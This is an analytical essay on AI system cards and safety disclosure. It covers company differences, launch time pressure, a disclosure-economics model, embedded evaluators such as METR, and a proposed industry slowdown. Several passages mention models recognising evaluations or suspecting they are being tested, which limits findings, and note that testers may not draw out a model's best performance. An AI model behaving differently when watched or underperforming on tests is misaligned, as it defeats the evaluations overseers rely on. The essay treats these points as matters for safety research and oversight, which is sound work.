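Most of the rows describe a change over time. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon was about as long as Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the month before. Google had therefore caught up with Anthropic on length within a year of its 26-page report. It overcame whatever had kept its earlier reports short, even though competition hadn't eased in the meantime.

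### What differs between the companies

In the 2025 Transparency Index, companies fell into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. Stanford HAI concluded that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives. The clusters do show that the market doesn't push every company to the same level. But the companies in the Index don't all face the same pressure to release quickly. IBM, which scored 95, doesn't try to release the world's most capable model every few months, so its score is weak evidence of how much OpenAI could disclose at OpenAI's pace. Attributing the differences to "priorities" may also just restate them, unless there is separate evidence of what a company's leaders wanted.

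Some evidence of that kind comes from what people at the companies think a card is for. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind saw Google's report mainly as a formal record of a decision. SpaceXAI wrote that its Grok 4.6 card was primarily meant to describe what the model can do. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions. What each company published fits these aims fairly well. Google left out results it already had, SpaceXAI gave capabilities nearly twice as many pages as safety, and Anthropic reported its own errors. However, a company can also adopt a purpose that suits the document it was going to publish anyway.

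Secrecy is a weaker explanation of the differences. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, the speaker recalled that a few years earlier the core methods for training language models were public, whereas outsiders now don't even know how many parameters the leading models have. Even so, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent the year overtaking one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all scored very badly on data and computing power in the Index because they keep that information secret. Since all three do this, secrecy can't explain why their safety sections are so different.

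There is little sign that customers reward better documentation. Downloads of open-weight models were almost unrelated to how much their cards covered. Large business customers may care more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Companies also compete for staff, and this may push them towards openness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that when new recruits joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says the same thing sometimes happens with customers and the media.

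Amodei gives no figures, and the story flatters his company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention a practice only to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Even so, a company that loses researchers to a more open rival has a reason to publish more, and this could help explain why Google and Meta now write much longer reports. If so, competition for staff and reputation pushes companies to publish fuller cards, even though the race to launch leaves them less time for testing.

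Legal risk doesn't explain the differences among the largest American developers, because California's SB 53 applies to all of them. It might explain why they have become more alike since 2025, although xAI started publishing cards on launch day in the autumn of 2025, before the law took effect. The law is more likely to affect how specific companies are willing to be, since a precise promise is easier to break.

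So the differences between companies probably come mostly from what their leaders and safety teams want the reports to do. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence for it is largely the companies' own explanations.

### Changes within one company

Haste is a better explanation when the cards being compared come from the same company. A company's lawyers, trade secrets and view of what a card is for usually change slowly, while its launch schedule can change within weeks.

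OpenAI's testing reportedly shrank from months for GPT-4 to days two years later, and Anthropic admitted to "time pressure" in its tests of Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the alignment chapter of the Opus 4.7 system card, and the model's comments also mentioned genuine time pressure. A model's opinion of its developer's schedule is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic chose to publish it.

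Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, expects these commitments to weaken as the commercial stakes rise, even if no one is negligent. She argues that a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't, and that companies write their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them.

The pressure can affect a company's judgement as well as its schedule. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. He didn't claim that this had led Anthropic to a wrong decision. But when the evidence is as evenly balanced as it was for Mythos 5 and biological weapons, even a mild preference for one answer could determine the conclusion.

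IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which employees said they feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us". OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such replies have some substance.

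Rushing a release probably affects the testing more than the length of the system card. A team can reuse most of the text from its last card, and critics notice a short card much sooner than a short test. A company in a hurry could therefore publish longer cards with weaker evidence in them. Google and Meta both wrote much more in 2026 than in 2025, but page counts don't show whether their testers had more time.

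Testing times might also fall because companies can now automate tests that people used to run by hand. Some weaknesses in the evidence also have nothing to do with the schedule. Astra so often suspected it was being tested that Apollo's findings would have been limited even with three months of testing.

More time before a launch doesn't necessarily go to the evaluators either, as Astra's slower release showed. If Google's account is right, a lack of testing time doesn't explain why the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late.

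### Why the market doesn't force disclosure

According to a well-known economic argument, companies can be expected to disclose both good and bad results even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describe sellers who know and can prove how good their product is, and who may stay silent but can't lie.

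Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average quality of 50, so every seller above 50 would gain by revealing its quality. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers were between 0 and 50 and would assume 25, so sellers above 25 would gain by disclosing too. Because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality, this continues until practically every seller discloses and only the very worst has nothing to gain by it.

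A cost of disclosure stops this process partway. Let the cost be *c*, in the same units as quality, and let *t* be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Sellers below *t* stay silent, so buyers assume a silent seller has quality *t*/2. A seller at *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. The two are equal when *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 10, the 20 per cent of sellers with the lowest-quality products stay silent, and if it costs 30, the lowest 60 per cent do. At a cost of 30, buyers value every product whose seller stays silent at 30, even one with a quality of 59, which is above average. So the more expensive disclosure is, the less a buyer can conclude from silence.

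Whether a developer publishes a system card may depend on the strength of its safety case and the burden of publishing, which includes staff time, delay, lost secrets and bad press. The same card is a greater burden for a company without an established evaluation team. When xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had bad results or hadn't assigned people to write up its results.

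The argument also assumes that all buyers read cards or notice when one is missing. Suppose only a quarter do, and the rest pay the same price regardless. The gain from disclosing falls to a quarter of what it was, while the cost stays the same, so the threshold rises to 2*c* divided by 0.25. At a cost of 10, the lowest 80 per cent now stay silent. Most customers will never read a 300-page card, so this may be more realistic than assuming that all buyers pay attention.

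Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers can prove what they say, but outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's tests. Even an honest result may prove less than it seems to. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear. Models probably recognise many of the tests, and testers may not be getting the models' best performance.

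Sellers in the two models also know their product's quality from the start. An AI developer has to run tests to find out, and if it expects to publish the results, it may skip a test it could fail. A reader who sees no result can't tell whether the developer withheld a bad score or never ran the test.

The most important difference is who gets hurt. Someone who buys a bad car has to drive it, but a business that buys access to a model with poor safeguards against biological misuse may be happy with it, because the danger falls mostly on other people. That business has little reason to pay less when a developer doesn't disclose the risk. The market could therefore work well for information about hallucinations or data leaks, which harm the customer directly, and still fail for information about catastrophic risks.

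Failing to publish a system card can still draw criticism. Journalists and researchers at rival companies noticed within weeks that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had no cards, and both companies then published one. They may have planned to do so anyway. The episodes suggest that outsiders can shame a company into publishing a card, but the card may contain little, as Google's six-page one did.

### What a week of delay is worth

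Anthropic put its revenue run rate (current sales scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion in May 2026. If a new model added 10 per cent to that, the extra sales would be $4.7 billion a year, or about $90 million a week. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which the extra sales would cover in less than two hours.

The calculation uses revenue rather than profit, and the company has to pay for the computing power that serves its customers. If that and other costs took 60 per cent of the new revenue, a week's delay would reduce profit by about $36 million. Some customers would also buy a week later, and if half the sales were postponed rather than lost, the loss would fall to $18 million. On the other hand, if a customer signed a year's contract with a competitor during that week, the company would lose much more than a week of sales to that customer. The 10 per cent is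 only an assumption, and a minor update might add almost no revenue.

A company that breaks the law could be fined for several violations at once, and it could also face lawsuits and lose contracts and staff. If a hurried release led to a serious accident, the damage could be far greater than anything the company had gained.

The comparison is also more relevant to testing than to writing. SB 53 requires so little that a large developer could comply with a one-page report, which needn't delay a launch by even a day. The $90 million matters when an evaluator asks for another week, because no law obliges the company to agree. Publishing a result the company already has costs far less.

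### Whether cards will get worse

Some people who follow AI safety expect system cards to get worse by default. Developers will have less time before each launch, so they will test earlier checkpoints more often and the model they release less often. Outsiders will have less time to read each card before the next one arrives. Developers will also have more valuable secrets to protect, so more of the argument will depend on evidence that readers can't see.

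AI-written cards could make this worse for a while. The danger is greatest when a model's reports are good enough for a tired team to accept but not good enough to rely on.

The most serious concern in the forecast is that companies will have stronger reasons to mislead. If models become more dangerous, a company that wants to call the risk low will have to depart further from the truth. Governments will also be readier to intervene, and companies will have more to lose from a delay. A company might then want to withhold information from its own staff as well as the public.

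Other forces may counteract these pressures. AI can repeat experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can. Companies may try harder because more people rely on the cards, and governments and rivals will have more reason to check them. The record so far is mixed. Google's and Meta's reports became much more informative in 2026, which doesn't fit a steady decline. But Anthropic's conclusions about automated research already depend partly on secret figures, and its outside testers already get little time. The forecast seems right about the pressures, but it is too early to confirm the predicted result.

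Critics shouldn't be harsher on a company that publishes a poor card than on one that publishes nothing, because that would encourage companies to stay silent. In the disclosure model, if criticism raises the cost of publishing from 10 to 15, the share of sellers that stay silent rises from 20 to 30 per cent. If critics also lower the value buyers place on a silent seller by 5 points, the share falls back to 20 per cent.

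Critics know that Anthropic accidentally exposed a model's reasoning during training because Anthropic disclosed it, and dropping the criticism would waste that disclosure. But they should also ask Google and SpaceXAI whether those companies have made the same mistake, and press for an answer.

### Reports that don't depend on the launch date

Shah's preferred remedy, publishing research papers after the launch, works better for new methods than for a particular model's results. A developer could publish provisional results on launch day and promise a fuller paper by a fixed date, since a paper described only as "forthcoming" could appear at any time.

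Periodic risk reports do more to relieve the time pressure of a launch. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, accepts that system cards are established but thinks other approaches are "importantly better". A report every few months can cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, which a launch document by design does not. A company also has less need to choose between finishing its analysis and releasing on time.

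A company that reports periodically risks putting off difficult questions until the next report, as happened with Fable 5. Periodic reports work best alongside a launch card that states what has changed and what the company still doesn't know.

Mowshowitz also can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has already shown that a company can submit one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. Mowshowitz has still learned a lot from the reports that companies wrote in good faith, including things that were embarrassing for them.

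AI-assisted drafting could save staff time, and checking is the safest place to start. A model could catch contradictions like those in Meta's Muse Spark report and Anthropic's Fable 5 card, and search every test transcript for signs of an intrusion. Letting a model write the conclusions is riskier, especially if it is the model under test or closely related to it. The company would also lose the discipline of having its own staff write out the argument.

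### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor with access to the evidence could check a claim without making the secrets behind it public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed going further, with embedded evaluators who have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

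This would make the three-day test less of a problem. An evaluator who has followed a model's development for months doesn't have to start from scratch when the final checkpoint arrives, and can see whether the company shortened a test or left one out of the card.

The arrangement depends heavily on what evaluators may publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

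Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

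Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the virology test, started there by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wants new evaluators to learn how the company works before it trusts them with more, which is reasonable for a few months. If these limits became permanent, Anthropic could block most of its reviewers from publishing.

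Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should be its embedded evaluator. Some of them compete for the work, so they have a stake in the question too, but the conflict of interest is real because a consultant that upsets Anthropic could lose much more than the evaluation contract.

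METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what access can achieve. METR began this work before the embedded programme, and Anthropic gave it interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

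In June, Anthropic argued in its Fable 5 system card that AI wasn't yet dramatically speeding up progress, and it based this partly on figures it kept secret. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated in the Opus 5.5 card that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took the report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

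METR's estimate is consistent with the card's, since "at least 1.5" includes 2 and METR's range includes 1.5. The two may also measure slightly different things. But the public now has an estimate from people outside Anthropic, one of whom drew a conclusion about the threshold that the company hadn't announced.

Readers still can't check METR's work. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed the important items it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster.

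His safety argument is good, because a faster race would increase the risk. It also supports what Anthropic would want to do for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it applies to. A government body with the right to see the full version could check without publishing anything.

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

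Access also can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves in other settings from a test. Anka Reuel, whose studies found many details missing from reporting, said that testing gets less accurate as companies move from single models to groups of agents. An outside evaluator working at Anthropic faces the same difficulty as Anthropic's own staff, but has less reason to hope for a particular answer.

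### An agreed slower pace

Even with these remedies, a company that waits while competitors launch is at a disadvantage. In September, Amodei made a broader proposal that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't want to halt training. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists testing and evaluation among the areas that would get more resources.

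An agreement to delay releases would reduce what each company loses by waiting. A company that waits alone may permanently lose customers to a rival. If all its rivals wait too, most of those customers have nowhere better to go, so the company makes those sales later instead of losing them. But each company would still gain by breaking the agreement, so the others need a way to check compliance, which is why Amodei put embedded evaluators first. He also acknowledged that some forms of coordination between competitors may be illegal without government support.

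Amodei proposed legislation in November that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the release also slips by six weeks, Anthropic would give up $540 million, at $90 million a week on the assumptions used above. A company willing to give up even a fraction of that could afford to allow its outside testers more than three days.

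Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers a slowdown insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but thinks testing and audits need real consequences. A leading company can also benefit from slowing everyone down, because its rivals get fewer chances to overtake it. That is a reason to let someone other than Amodei set the terms, even if the proposal is right.

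A slower pace would improve system cards only if the extra weeks went to testers. A company could easily use them to improve the product or prepare a bigger launch instead. An agreement could prevent that by guaranteeing outside evaluators a minimum number of days with the final model and requiring the company to state in the card how many days they actually got.
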